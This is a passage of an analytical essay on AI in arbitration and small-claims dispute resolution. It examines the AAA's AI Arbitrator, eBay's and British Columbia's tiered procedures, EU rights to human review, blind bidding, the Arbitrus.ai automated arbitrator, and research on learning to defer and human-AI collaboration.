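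Oddly, the program chooses the person who will check its work. This is probably harmless, because the AAA replaces an arbitrator a party objects to, but it removes the choice of arbitrator that the Quebec judgment partly rested on.

### The fee and the claimed savings

A claim costs $2,500 to file, including the arbitrator's pay, and a counterclaim costs another $2,500. The roofer would pay nearly a third of what he hopes to recover. If the homeowner counterclaims for the cost of repairing the roof, they will together have spent $5,000 on an $8,000 dispute, though the award can shift the cost from one to the other. The argument about small claims is therefore stronger for a subcontractor who is owed $40,000 than for the roofer.

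The American Arbitration Association (AAA) claims that its AI Arbitrator cuts costs by at least 35% and time by 20–25%. In October 2025, before the system was open for cases, the AAA attributed both figures to "early testing". A footnote to its handout *AI Arbitrator* (2025) adds only that they are based on documents-only construction cases. The product page now attributes them to "early results", but according to Quinn Emanuel the system had not issued any awards by March 2026, so the figures can't originally have come from finished cases.

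They are also hard to reconcile with the AAA's other estimates. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) gives the AAA's projection as 30 to 45 days for a case that would usually take 60 to 75, a cut of 50% at the low end of the ranges and 40% at the high end. Yet under the rules, a case without a counterclaim can take 45 business days, or nine weeks, plus the time for feedback on the summary. The parties' deadlines account for 40 of those 45 days. Faster drafting can shorten only the last five, so most of any saving would have to come from tight deadlines and early filing, which a human arbitrator could also encourage.

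The cost figure is more plausible. If it refers to the AAA's own charges, a $2,500 fee that is 35–45% lower implies an ordinary price of roughly $3,850 to $4,550. The fast-track arbitrator alone cost $1,750. The AAA's handout and product page do not show the calculation or whether it includes lawyers' fees.

### Use so far

Quinn Emanuel attributes the slow start partly to the need for both sides to agree. A party who expects to lose has little reason to agree to a faster decision. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has nevertheless widened the tool's scope. Its *AI Arbitration Explained* still limited the tool to construction disputes in mid-July 2026, but the product page now also offers it for commercial cases. Bloomberg Government reports that the AAA expects the tool to eventually cover consumer and employment law. As of the July release, the platform accepted only monetary claims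 and did not offer binding arbitration in California.

Neither the product page nor the release notes give the number of cases or the share of drafts that arbitrators have changed. The share would be especially useful, and the AAA should be able to produce it, because Didia lists human edits among the ways the AAA monitors accuracy.

### How closely the arbitrator has to look

Brauer (2026), in *AAA-ICDR® Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution*, objects that small disputes which used to go to a single arbitrator on a fixed fee now go to AI as "a finder of fact and law". The AAA replies that an experienced arbitrator validates every output for logic, fairness and legal soundness. The value of this check depends on how thorough it is, and the rules set no standard beyond a general duty to act diligently and in good faith. An arbitrator who reads only the draft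 and not the exhibits could argue that he has met that duty.

The compulsory feedback on key issues is a better safeguard than the promise, because it makes the arbitrator engage with the reasoning before a finished award exists. But until the July 2026 release, one fault let arbitrators move on to the amounts without completing the feedback, and another let the program calculate an award from an unfinished analysis. The AAA fixed both and listed others that remained. For example, the case overview could wrongly indicate that the claimant had filed no position statement, and the analysis of key issues could fail to appear. The AAA asks users who notice these faults to get in touch so that it can confirm the arbitrator has everything, but the parties are unlikely to report a missing analysis, since they would never have seen it.

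Arbitrators can also ask a built-in AI assistant about the documents. This is convenient for finding an invoice but a poor way to check the program's summary, for the same reason that Singapore's courts don't accept a second AI as a check on the first. Before the July release, the assistant could give the same answer about different documents.

An arbitrator using the AI Arbitrator, unlike the one in the 2002 case, can read the program's analysis before committing to any view. The AAA could easily change this by asking arbitrators for a provisional view on each issue before showing them the analysis. It would then also learn how often the analysis changes their minds.

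The timetable adds pressure to approve. The award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' feedback, and the AAA may extend this only in "unusual and exceptional circumstances". In that time the arbitrator has to consider the comments, edit the issues, respond to the analysis and revise the draft. Defenders can fairly reply that these are simple cases and that a flat fee already tempted arbitrators to hurry. But the parties can see when an arbitrator working alone has hurried, because the award tends to be thinly reasoned, whereas a hurried reviewer can sign a draft that looks thorough. Only studies of reviewers can show how often they miss errors.

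### Learning from past awards

The AAA and QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm, trained the AI Arbitrator on more than 1,500 AAA construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts. The AAA says this is better than using generic legal text because awards contain the reasoning of real arbitrators. Quinn Emanuel add that relying on past outcomes makes new ones more predictable.

A program that learns from past arbitrators can also learn their mistakes. Courts seldom correct an arbitrator's error of law, so appeals don't filter awards as they do judgments. Arbitrators leave out of their awards whatever evidence they thought unimportant, so a program trained only on awards would learn how they justify their conclusions but much less about how they choose what to rely on.

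According to Akin Gump, the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) answer is that it detected and corrected biases and had construction specialists give regular feedback. The AAA's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* says that it also restricts the models to defined bodies of material and has them retrieve sources. Before launch, the AAA evaluated the system against completed cases.

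Comparing drafts with completed cases is a sensible start, but it mainly measures agreement with the kind of arbitrator whose awards the program learned from. If those arbitrators tended to favour contractors over owners, a program with the same tendency would score well. Monitoring human edits is also a weak check, because few edits could mean that the drafts are good or that arbitrators aren't reading them. A more informative test would be to give several arbitrators the same files without the draft and see whether the program differs from them more than they differ from one another.

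### What the parties have agreed to

The obvious reply to the non-delegation rule is that any delegation here is disclosed. Under the AAA's rules, both sides consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI Arbitrator. The human arbitrator then reviews that decision, revises it as needed, validates it and finalizes it. The 2002 South African judgment leaves room for such an agreement as long as the assistant does not usurp the decision, and a program seems to meet that condition if the arbitrator reviews its draft seriously.

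Akin Gump are more cautious. They think consent reduces the risk that a party will accuse the tribunal of exceeding its powers. A losing party might still argue in an enforcing court that the award was not "made by arbitrators", in the words of the New York Convention, or that it is contrary to the public policy of the court's country. Parties can't waive a state's public policy by contract, so a company that may need to enforce an award abroad should check the law there first.

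The parties have also consented only to a machine's draft with human review, so an arbitrator who signed without reading would break their agreement. A court could then find a failure to follow the applicable procedure, as Justice Sheehan did with the Quebec award. This argument has been slightly stronger since February 2026, when the American Arbitration Association added the words "revising as needed" to its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025).

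Proving such a failure would be very difficult. The homeowner never sees the draft, so she can't tell whether the arbitrator changed it. She has also agreed not to call the arbitrator or the AAA's staff as witnesses, and the AAA decides which case documents are too confidential to release. Giving both sides the draft once the arbitrator has signed would help a good deal. It would also give losing parties more material for challenges, which may be why the AAA withholds it, but without the draft both sides are consenting to a review they can't verify.

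It is less clear that the consent is informed. The AAA calls the machine's output a decision in its rules, but its product page describes the AI as "mainly" an analytical and summarizing tool. Someone who relied on that page would underestimate how much the program does. The filing form also selected a binding award by default, although the rules offer a non-binding one, until the July 2026 release made users choose. However, the AAA has tightened the consent requirement. Read literally, the 2025 rules started the timetable when a respondent let the deadline pass without replying. The current rules start it only after the respondent has agreed.

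This is probably enough to answer the objection in arbitration between two construction firms that have lawyers and agree after the dispute has arisen. It would be a much weaker answer for an employee who accepted a clause in a standard contract on her first day at work, and Quinn Emanuel note that parties can agree to the AI Arbitrator in advance. If the AAA extends the system to consumer and employment disputes, it could avoid this weakness by requiring fresh consent once the dispute exists. This answer to the objection isn't available in court.

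### The same engine without an arbitrator

In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced the Resolution Simulator, which applies the AI Arbitrator's reasoning to one party's submissions and produces a simulated decision. No human arbitrator reviews the decision and it is not binding, so there is no handover. The AAA offers the simulator for planning and settlement preparation. According to Quinn Emanuel, the AAA also hopes that trying it will make parties less sceptical of the AI Arbitrator.

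A non-binding forecast can still do harm, because the simulator works from one side's account. If the roofer leaves out the homeowner's photographs, the simulator may predict that he will win the full $8,000, and he may then turn down a fair offer of $6,000. He would get a more useful forecast by including the best case he can make for her.

The roofer could also rehearse in the simulator, which users can reach from the same dashboard as the AI Arbitrator. He could try several versions of his submission and file the one that does best, which would give him an advantage over a homeowner who had not done the same. The arbitrator would then receive a draft from a program on which one side had already practised, and nothing in the rules requires the roofer to disclose the practice.

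## The view that the machine should decide first and a person only if asked

Some designers would bring in a person only when a party objects to the machine's decision. Singapore's courts are exploring this for some kinds of dispute, and eBay has done something similar for about twenty years. The American Arbitration Association instead has an arbitrator review every draft award, including those both sides would have accepted.

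### Why people might come last

Colin Rule built eBay's in-house dispute system and ran it from 2003 to 2011. Rule (2017), in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System*, explains that even 1,000 skilled mediators could not have handled its 60 million disputes a year. Each mediator would have had to finish a case about every two minutes. The average dispute was worth $100, and few people will pay a $30 fee to resolve a $50 dispute, so without software there would usually have been no procedure at all.

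Letting the machine decide first also saves human decision-makers' time for the parties who want it. A magistrate with 50 hours for 100 small claims can give each one half an hour. If the software's first answer satisfies both sides in 90 of them, she can spend five hours on each of the other ten. This arrangement also partly meets the non-delegation objection, because anyone who wants a person to decide their case can still have one.

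Speed is another argument for this view. Rule (2013), in *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress*, concluded that eBay buyers would rather lose a dispute quickly than wait. He compared what several hundred thousand buyers spent in the three months before and after a given month. Buyers who filed no dispute that month spent 108% of their earlier total, while buyers who filed one spent 114%. Those who settled amicably spent 117%, and even those who lost increased their spending more than buyers who had no dispute. Spending fell only among buyers whose cases took longer than six weeks, who made up less than 1% of the accounts.

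That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Buyers weren't randomly assigned to have disputes or to wait, so those who file may be more committed to the site, and slow cases may be the nastier ones. Spending also measures loyalty to eBay rather than the accuracy of its decisions, since a buyer who wrongly lost $20 may well keep shopping there. Still, probably few people would choose to wait six months for a $50 refund.

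### eBay's staircase

Rule's team built a three-step procedure. Software first helps the buyer work out what has gone wrong, which can end the matter early. It might tell a buyer worried about a late parcel, for example, that delivery from that seller's area usually takes seven days. The buyer and seller then negotiate through the site. If they fail, eBay or its payment company at the time, PayPal, decides. Either party can move the case to the next step without the other's agreement.

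The software controls how the negotiation starts. Rule's team found that the first message usually set the tone, and that buyers wrote bad ones because they were angry. So the buyer chose from a list of reasons and the software wrote the message, while the seller, who had a reputation to protect, could write freely. Rule also insisted that the process end in a decision, because a seller who already has the money gains by stalling.

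Rule (2010), in *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads*, wrote that software resolved 90% of eBay's disputes on its own. Most cases ended amicably, so that figure must include many buyers and sellers who reached agreement through the site's forms and messages. It doesn't mean that algorithms decided nine cases in ten, as people often assume. The other 10% would still have left eBay's staff with six million cases a year.

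eBay confirmed in 2015 that algorithms decided some of its disputes, and said that these were cases meeting specific criteria, according to ChannelX's *Computers rule on some eBay UK disputes* (2015). ChannelX's own examples of suitable cases were a missing payment, an item that the seller never marked as sent and a parcel without tracking. A platform can check all of these in its own records, which it could not do in a dispute over whether a roof leaks.

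At eBay, the purest example of a machine deciding first is the procedure for buyers who win an auction and don't pay. The seller reports the unpaid item, and the buyer has seven days to say that he has paid, will pay now or does not want to pay. The seller can then end the discussion and give him a strike. eBay automatically suspends buyers who get too many strikes in a short time. The software also grants every first appeal automatically, so a member of staff gets involved only if the buyer makes a second appeal.

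First appeals always succeeded and made up 98% of the total, so staff had only a few thousand appeals to read each year out of millions of cases. If those few thousand were the remaining 2%, buyers must have made roughly 100,000 to 250,000 appeals a year. That is a small share of the cases, though many cases would have ended without a strike. eBay did not tell buyers that a first appeal always succeeded, and every buyer who accepted a first strike without appealing kept a mark that he could have removed by filling in a form.

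Automatically granting an appeal works for strikes because removing one takes nothing from the seller. It would not work for the roofer and the homeowner, because granting her appeal would take his money.

### British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal

Most courts still avoid AI decision-making, as Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy note, but some public bodies have adopted eBay's tiers. The Civil Resolution Tribunal (CRT) in British Columbia opened in 2016, and its cases include small claims of up to C$5,000, condominium disputes and some vehicle accident claims. A user begins with the Solution Explorer, a free online tool that asks questions and offers legal information and template letters. If she files a claim, she can negotiate with the other side on a private platform. A case manager then tries to help them agree, and if that fails, a tribunal member makes a decision enforceable like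 a court order.

| Stage | Who does the work | What brings in the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| eBay: diagnosis | Software | The buyer opens a dispute |
| eBay: negotiation | The parties, through forms and messages | Either party asks for a decision |
| eBay: decision | eBay, using algorithms in some cases | An appeal |
| eBay: unpaid items | Software, at the seller's prompting | The buyer's second appeal |
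| CRT: Solution Explorer | Software | The user files a claim |
| CRT: negotiation | The parties, on an online platform | They fail to agree |
| CRT: facilitation | A case manager | They fail to agree |
| CRT: decision | A tribunal member | A court challenge |

The CRT's only automated stage is the Solution Explorer, which decides nothing. The tribunal therefore shows only that a public body can use software before a person decides, though people sometimes cite it as proof that a public body can let machines decide first.

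According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025), people used the Solution Explorer 35,146 times in the year to March 2025, and only 25% of those uses led to a claim. The tribunal thinks this suggests that many users solved their problems themselves. Some surely did, but others may have given up, and the tribunal can't easily tell them apart because the tool is anonymous. Of the 6,928 disputes it closed that year, 54% ended in agreement or withdrawal, 23% in a final decision, and 16% because someone failed to respond or broke the rules.

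The average dispute at the Civil Resolution Tribunal took 277 days, up from 150 two years earlier. New claims have risen by 66% since 2021/22, and the tribunal says its budget has not kept up. It had 4,589 small claims open in March 2025 and 6,648 in a later monthly count. Software at the start of a procedure evidently does not shorten the queue much when a person still has to handle every claim that gets past it.

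Supporters of machine-first decisions could reasonably argue for using them when the respondent never replies. This happened in 1,009 of the year's cases, and a tribunal member ruled without hearing from the respondent, generally assuming that they were liable. A program could do most of that work, but some of those respondents may never have known about the claim.

### The legal right to a person

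European law already allows machines to decide first in some cases. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as adopted in 2016, covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on an individual. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with that individual requires it, a law authorises it or the individual has explicitly consented. If the decision rests on contract or consent, the individual can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Article 22 would probably cover a program's binding ruling that the homeowner owes $6,000. A construction company could not rely on the article, because it protects only individuals.

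A company might try to avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee click "approve" on everything. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities rules this out by requiring meaningful oversight from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the same idea to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court was not satisfied that their role was more than symbolic.

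Later that year the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that an automatically generated credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A dispute program's assessment might also count as one if the official who issues the ruling nearly always follows it.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025) creates a broader right to human review in consumer disputes that go to an out-of-court body. The right applies whenever the body uses automated means in its decision-making, even if a person makes the final decision. According to the preamble, this covers any automated means that influence whether the body takes the case or how the case ends, but not those used for purely administrative or technical tasks. The body must tell both parties in advance that it will use automated means. It must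 also let either party request a review of the outcome by a person on its staff, and tell them that they have this right. The reviewer must meet the directive's standards of expertise, independence and impartiality.

Suppose the homeowner complains to such a body about the roofer, and an official there uses a program to identify the issues before deciding. The homeowner would seem to be entitled to a second human review, even though a person has already decided her case. The GDPR probably would not entitle her to one unless the official had relied heavily on the program.

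The directive does not specify whether the reviewer must start afresh or may just check the machine's result, whereas Singapore's plan provides for a full decision by a judge. The provision sets no deadline or fee for the review. The preamble states that consumers should pay at most a nominal fee for the whole procedure, so a high charge for review would be hard to defend. The directive entered into force on 19 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and the Council adopted Directive (EU) 2025/2647*, but member states must put it into national law and could settle these details there.

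### Who asks and who doesn't

A sensible person asks for review if her chance of success, multiplied by what she would gain, is worth more than the fee and effort of asking. Suppose software decides that the homeowner owes $6,000, and she thinks there is a 40% chance that a judge would reduce that to $3,000. Review is worth $1,200 to her, so she would accept a modest fee and some paperwork. If she had the same chance of recovering $50 on eBay, review would be worth $20, which hardly justifies an evening of collecting screenshots.

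The right to ask for a person to review a decision is weakest in the smallest disputes, where machine decisions make the most economic sense. If a program wrongly took $20 from each of a million buyers, they would lose $20 million in total, but very few would find it worth objecting. A low rate of requests may mean that the decisions are good, that the mistakes are too small to contest, or that people do not recognise them.

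In 2024/25 the CRT's members made 1,097 default decisions, which are made against parties who have not responded or have broken the rules. They ruled on only 83 requests to cancel such decisions, some perhaps about decisions from earlier years, and granted 73, generally because the respondent had never received notice of the claim. Between April 2019 and March 2022 they had granted only 158 of 368. Since almost nine in ten of the 2024/25 requests succeeded, other people with good grounds probably never made one. People made these default decisions, so the figures don't measure machine error, but a respondent who never received notice would be no more likely to challenge a program's decision.

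Designers also add obstacles of their own:

- **Penalties.** eBay warns Australian sellers that if they ask it to step in and it sides with the buyer, this can count against their performance rating. That discourages hopeless requests, but a careful seller with a good case may stay away too.
- **New evidence.** On its UK site, eBay gives buyers 30 days to appeal and requires new information. A buyer who thinks that eBay misread the photographs she has already sent may have nothing new to send.
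- **Deadlines.** Before Rule's redesign, eBay sellers complained that the procedure for reclaiming fees on unpaid items was full of hidden time limits, which maximised the chance that they would miss one.
- **Fees.** eBay charged $130 for an independent review of unfair feedback, partly so that sellers would pick their cases.

Sometimes it is unclear how to appeal. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6195491* concerns a British seller who lost both her item and the money after eBay sided with the buyer. She was first told that she could appeal, though not online, and later that she could not appeal at all.

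Some friction is probably unavoidable. If asking took no money or effort, nearly every loser would ask, and the magistrate would be back to spending half an hour on each case. A fee that the tribunal refunds when the request succeeds would be better than a non-refundable one, because it falls mainly on weak requests. It would still put off someone who can't spare the money for a month.

No fee structure will bring in people who do not know they have been wronged. To find these errors, the tribunal could have a person decide a random sample of unchallenged cases from scratch. A sample of 400 could estimate an error rate of about 5% to within roughly two percentage points. This would cost far less than reviewing every case, and it would catch the $20 mistakes that no individual has a reason to pursue.

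### Blind bidding

Software can also end a dispute without judging it. In blind bidding, each side secretly enters a figure, and the software announces a settlement if the figures overlap. The American company Cybersettle began offering this for insurance claims in the late 1990s. Suppose the roofer enters $5,000 as the least he will take and the homeowner enters $6,000 as the most she will pay. If the rule is to split the difference, the case settles at $5,500. If she enters $4,500 instead, there is no deal, and neither learns the other's figure.

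The software makes no finding about the roof, so nobody needs to check for mistakes about it. Each party has named a figure they can accept, and the result is an ordinary settlement contract. As an example of complete automation by consent, it is hard to object to.

Its weakness is that each side has a reason not to enter its true limit. The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this kind of bidding in 1983. Suppose each side thinks the other's true limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $8,000. In the best-known equilibrium of their model, the roofer enters two thirds of his true minimum plus $2,000, and the homeowner enters two thirds of her true maximum plus about $667. If he will accept $5,000 and she will pay $6,000, he enters $5,333 and she enters $4,667. The software reports no overlap, although both would have accepted any figure between $5,000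 and $6,000.

In that equilibrium the parties reach a deal only if her limit exceeds his by at least $2,000, so they miss 7 of every 16 possible deals. Several rounds of bidding may help, but they also give each side a reason to start low and wait.

A settlement reflects what people need as well as what they are owed. A roofer who has to pay his workers on Friday may enter $3,000 for a claim that a judge would value at $8,000, and the software would record a settlement at that figure as a success.

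### An arbitrator without a person

Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, want software to decide who is right as well. Their commercial interest is clear from the title. Gandall and McLaren run Fortuna Arbitration, which was due to launch its Arbitrus.ai service in February 2025, according to LawSites' *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI-Powered Arbitration Service Promising Reduced Costs* (2025).

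Gandall and colleagues base their argument on freedom of contract. A country would have to rebuild its legal system around an automated judge, but two companies can agree to one in a contract clause and drop it if they dislike the results. In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to enforce agreements to arbitrate. Gandall and colleagues think companies will accept literal readings of their contracts in return for predictability, and will rewrite any clause that the machine applies badly. Eventually, a company could ask the program whether a planned action would breach the contract and get the same answer the program would later give as arbitrator. The service could not do this at launch.

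They also think human arbitrators are worse than people suppose, because an arbitrator knows that a company that keeps losing before him may choose someone else next time. A program has no such incentive to favor the company. The price is a flat $10,000, while they say an average enterprise case costs more than $100,000. The flat price may be a good deal for two companies, but it is more than the roofer's whole claim.

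Arbitrus reaches its result before it produces any reasons. Several statistical models vote on whether the claimant wins, the respondent wins, each gets something or the case ends some other way, and the more accurate models have more weight. Language models then find similar cases and write an explanation of the winning outcome. Writing the explanation therefore can't expose a mistake in the outcome, whereas the Quebec judgment describes drafting as a way for a judge to find such mistakes. The loser also reads a justification that played no part in the decision.

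To test the system, the team had AI write both sides' arguments in 100 hypothetical disputes. Researchers then checked the rulings and found no invented material, no unanswered questions and two instances of poorly supported sources. This is a decent result on citations, but it does not support the article's claim that Arbitrus performs "just as well as human arbitrators", because no human arbitrators decided the same cases and nobody graded whether the right side had won. In one example, about a refused health insurance claim, the analysis does not settle whether the refusal was justified. It concludes that the insurer "may have acted within its rights" but that the refusal "may not be entirely justified".

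The system used models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which today's models far surpass, so its vaguer passages are weak evidence of what a similar product could do now. But better models alone would not solve the problem of writing reasons for a result already decided.

People still take part in the procedure, despite how it is marketed. A person confirms any ruling that would end a case early and checks the amount of each award, because language models were unreliable at arithmetic. People also review the output for new clients and hear appeals on very limited grounds. Gandall and colleagues expect to phase out the quality checks and the appeals as the machine proves reliable, which would remove the last way for parties to ask for a person.

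### Neutrality, consent and enforcement

American courts can refuse to enforce a contract term that is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. Gandall and colleagues argue that an arbitration clause is unconscionable only if it does not provide a neutral arbitrator, and that a robot "physically cannot be partial". If someone programmed it to favour the company, the bias would be visible in the code.

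This reply fails because Fortuna, the business that runs the program, still wants repeat customers. The article even suggests training models to suit particular industries. Its example is insurers, who might prefer rulings that cite their policy wording rather than common-law rules, and that choice can decide a claim. A bias learned in training may not appear in the code, and a losing policyholder has no obvious way to look for it.

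As with the AI Arbitrator, consent is a weak answer when a customer has only ticked a box, and here she also can't propose the amendments that are supposed to correct the machine's readings. Gandall and colleagues acknowledge that a dominant company might choose the machine with little input from anyone else. They make the contracting parties responsible for explaining the risks, which in practice means trusting the company that wrote the clause to explain them.

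It is unsettled whether a court would enforce an award made without a human arbitrator. The Federal Arbitration Act helps Fortuna because it tells courts to follow the parties' chosen method of appointing an arbitrator and does not define "arbitrator". But it also lets courts set awards aside for arbitrators' corruption or misconduct, and a judge could infer from this that Congress had people in mind. Abroad, the New York Convention's phrase "made by arbitrators" is a bigger obstacle for Fortuna than for the American Arbitration Association, whose awards a person signs. French law allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator in domestic cases.

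Fortuna could have someone sign each award, but if that person never looked at the case, the signature would be the sort of token involvement that the Amsterdam court rejected. A more promising route is to avoid calling the result an award. Two parties can agree to be bound by a surveyor's valuation, and they could presumably agree to owe whatever figure a program produces. If the loser refused to pay, the winner would have to sue for breach of contract, and a judge would consider the usual defences, including unfairness.

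Suppose the roofer and the homeowner made such an agreement and the program decided that she owed $6,000. She could still refuse to pay, and he would have to bring the case to a person. A marketplace that holds the money can take it from the loser's balance, as eBay did with the British seller, so there the loser has to take the case to a judge.

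## The view that cases should be sorted between machine and person

eBay let algorithms decide a dispute only if it met specific criteria, such as a missing payment. Some legal scholars and computer scientists would build a whole procedure on this principle. A tribunal would look at each claim on arrival and give it to the program or the person, whichever is likely to decide it better. A magistrate who received the roofing dispute would start from the file and not from a machine's draft.

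Sorting cases between machine and person means that no arbitrator has to stay alert through a hundred drafts that are nearly all fine, and a party can get a person without first noticing that a machine has made a mistake. But a claim sent to the wrong one may never be moved to the other.

### Rules for machines, discretion for people

The legal version of the proposal sorts cases by whether they call for discretion. Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, contrast "codified justice", which applies standard rules in a standard way, with "equitable justice", which leaves room for moral judgment in the individual case. They expect AI to push courts toward codified justice because it is efficient and at least looks impartial. One response they consider is a division of labour in which people keep some decisions.

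Wu (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Eat the Law?*, is more enthusiastic. He wants designers to model their systems on the autopilot, which does most of the flying but leaves emergencies to a pilot, rather than on the self-driving car. His evidence comes from social media companies, where software handles routine decisions about forbidden posts and people handle the hard ones. He thinks courts should start by automating routine motions and perhaps frivolous cases. He considers it backward to start with bail and sentencing, where a decision can change someone's life.

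According to Wu, a case can be hard in three ways. Software may miss the context, as when someone who says she will kill her husband is only annoyed with him. Values may conflict, or a rule may lead to an absurd result, such as letting a murderer inherit from his victim. Or the stakes may be so high that a person should decide regardless.

Wu's point about context is weaker now, because current language models rarely mistake a figure of speech for a threat. He was writing about software that could do little more than follow rules and repeat patterns, and he accepted that this might change. His other two reasons hold up better. Even if a program can reason well about the murderous heir, people may still want a person to make the exception.

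Small claims, though, are often better sorted by whether the facts are contested than by how much discretion the decision requires. The roofing dispute is hard because the evidence conflicts, and it involves no clash of values. Re and Solow-Niederman suggest that machines could do some kinds of fact-finding while a judge applies the law, but in this dispute the machine would then decide nearly everything that matters.

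A tribunal can also sort the questions within a case. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of video refereeing in football. Video generally settles whether a goal was scored, but it is only advisory for penalties and sendings-off, which involve a judgment of fairness. Similarly, software could calculate the interest on the roofer's invoice while the magistrate rules on the leak.

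The line between cases for machines and cases for people may move. Re and Solow-Niederman warn that if rule-bound claims are much cheaper to decide, lawmakers have a reason to rewrite the law so that more claims can be decided by machine. A statute could, for example, replace "reasonable workmanship" with a checklist of materials and measurements. Roofing disputes would then be easy to automate, but a roofer who met every item on the list would win even if the roof still leaked.

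### The deferral rule

Computer scientists call the formal version of this sorting "learning to defer". Older programs declined to answer when their confidence fell below a fixed level. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, compare the program with the person who would take over. If all errors are equally bad and the person's time is ignored, the program should pass a case on when its best answer is no more likely to be right than the person's. A program whose best answer has only a 60% chance of being right should therefore keep a case that a magistrate would get right 55% of the time.

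People's time is not free, so the rule needs another term. Let *m* be the probability that the machine gets a claim wrong, *h* the probability that a person does, *L* the cost of an error and *c* the cost of the person's time. The claim should go to the person when

*mL* > *hL* + *c*, or equivalently *m* − *h* > *c*/*L*.

Suppose a tribunal receives 1,000 claims. Of these, 700 are routine, and the machine gets 4% of them wrong while a person gets 8% wrong, perhaps through haste or boredom. The other 300 depend on contested facts, and the machine gets 25% of them wrong while a person gets 12% wrong. Each human hearing costs $300, and the machine's costs are negligible.

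| Who decides | Errors in routine claims | Errors in contested claims | All errors | Cost of hearings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine only | 28 | 75 | 103 | $0 |
| People only | 56 | 36 | 92 | $300,000 |
| Sorted | 28 | 36 | 64 | $90,000 |
| Sorted, with 60 contested claims sent to the machine by mistake | 28 | 43.8 | 71.8 | $72,000 |

Sorting cases leads to fewer errors than using people alone, and it costs less. Compared with using the machine alone, it costs $90,000 more and prevents 39 errors, so it is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about $2,308. The formula gives the same figure, since $300 divided by the difference of 13 percentage points is about $2,308.

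There is no obvious way to measure the loss from an error. If the homeowner wrongly pays the roofer $3,000, an economist might say that society has lost much less than that, because the roofer is $3,000 better off. A tribunal that is supposed to do justice between the two would presumably count her whole loss. Choosing between these measures is a moral decision, and it determines how many people get a hearing.

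In practice the program has to estimate *m* and *h* for each claim before anyone has heard it. The magistrate may learn things by questioning the roofer that aren't in the file, but the program has to use the file alone to estimate how much a hearing would help.

A program can share cases with people more effectively if it learns to classify and to defer at the same time than if it is trained on all the claims and then compared with a separate estimate of how reliable people are. Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which an expert classifies the larger of two groups of cases perfectly, while the program can only separate answers with a straight line. If the program trains on both groups, it settles on a compromise line that suits neither. If it learns to classify and defer together, it can leave the larger group to the expert and find the right line for the smaller one. The difference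 is greatest for programs with little capacity or data, so it probably matters less for a large language model.

Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on photographs, offensive posts and chest X-rays, partly with simulated experts. More recent work deals with complications that a real tribunal would have, since it has several magistrates who come and go, and some know more than others about a subject such as roofs. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) covers choosing among several experts, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers experts who vary.

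### Automate, assist or leave it to a person

A tribunal could also send a claim to a person along with the machine's assessment. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an experiment on when this helps. The researchers paid people recruited online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these estimates to match how often such statements were true.

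In the first stage, about 1,500 people saw the program's probability for every statement. When it was 50%, which made the program no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to accept the program's answer. The best policy was therefore to automate those statements and send people only the ones between 33% and 69%.

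A second stage compared several policies on new participants:

| Policy | Correct |
|---|---|
| Sorted, and people see the AI's assessment | 74.9% |
| Sorted, and people do not see it | 74.7% |
| Program alone | 73.3% |
| People judge everything with the AI's assessment | 72.3% |
| People judge everything without it | 68.9% |

Once the program had handled the statements it could classify with high confidence, showing people its assessment of the others made no significant difference. If the same is true of disputes, the magistrate loses little by deciding the roofing case without the machine's assessment. Giving everyone an assistant worked less well than sorting, mainly because people were too confident in their own information.

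A study of professional radiologists reached a similar conclusion. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), recommends assigning cases either to a person or to AI, but rarely to a person assisted by AI, unless radiologists can learn to use the assistance better. The radiologists in the study gave too little weight to the AI's information and did not account for its overlap with what they already knew.

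*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines what happens when a person and a machine rely on overlapping information. If the person treats the machine's opinion as independent evidence, they count the shared information twice. Where the overlap is severe, the machine alone is the best choice as soon as it is more capable than the person. Where the overlap is moderate, the machine has to be better than the person by some margin to be the best choice alone, because an assisted person still does better than an unassisted one. This suggests that assistance has less to offer in a documents-only dispute, where the arbitrator and the program read the same file, than in a case with a hearing.

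The gain from sorting also shrinks as the machine improves. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, with internet access, replaced GPT-4o. The share of statements that should go to people falls from 45.5% to 13.9%, and sorting's advantage over full automation falls from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. At $300 a hearing, preventing one error would cost about $5,900 with the older model and $10,400 with the newer one. A lay person with a search engine is a poor substitute for a magistrate who can question both sides, so these figures are little help in deciding where a tribunal should draw its own line. But they suggest that it should recalculate the line whenever it changes models.

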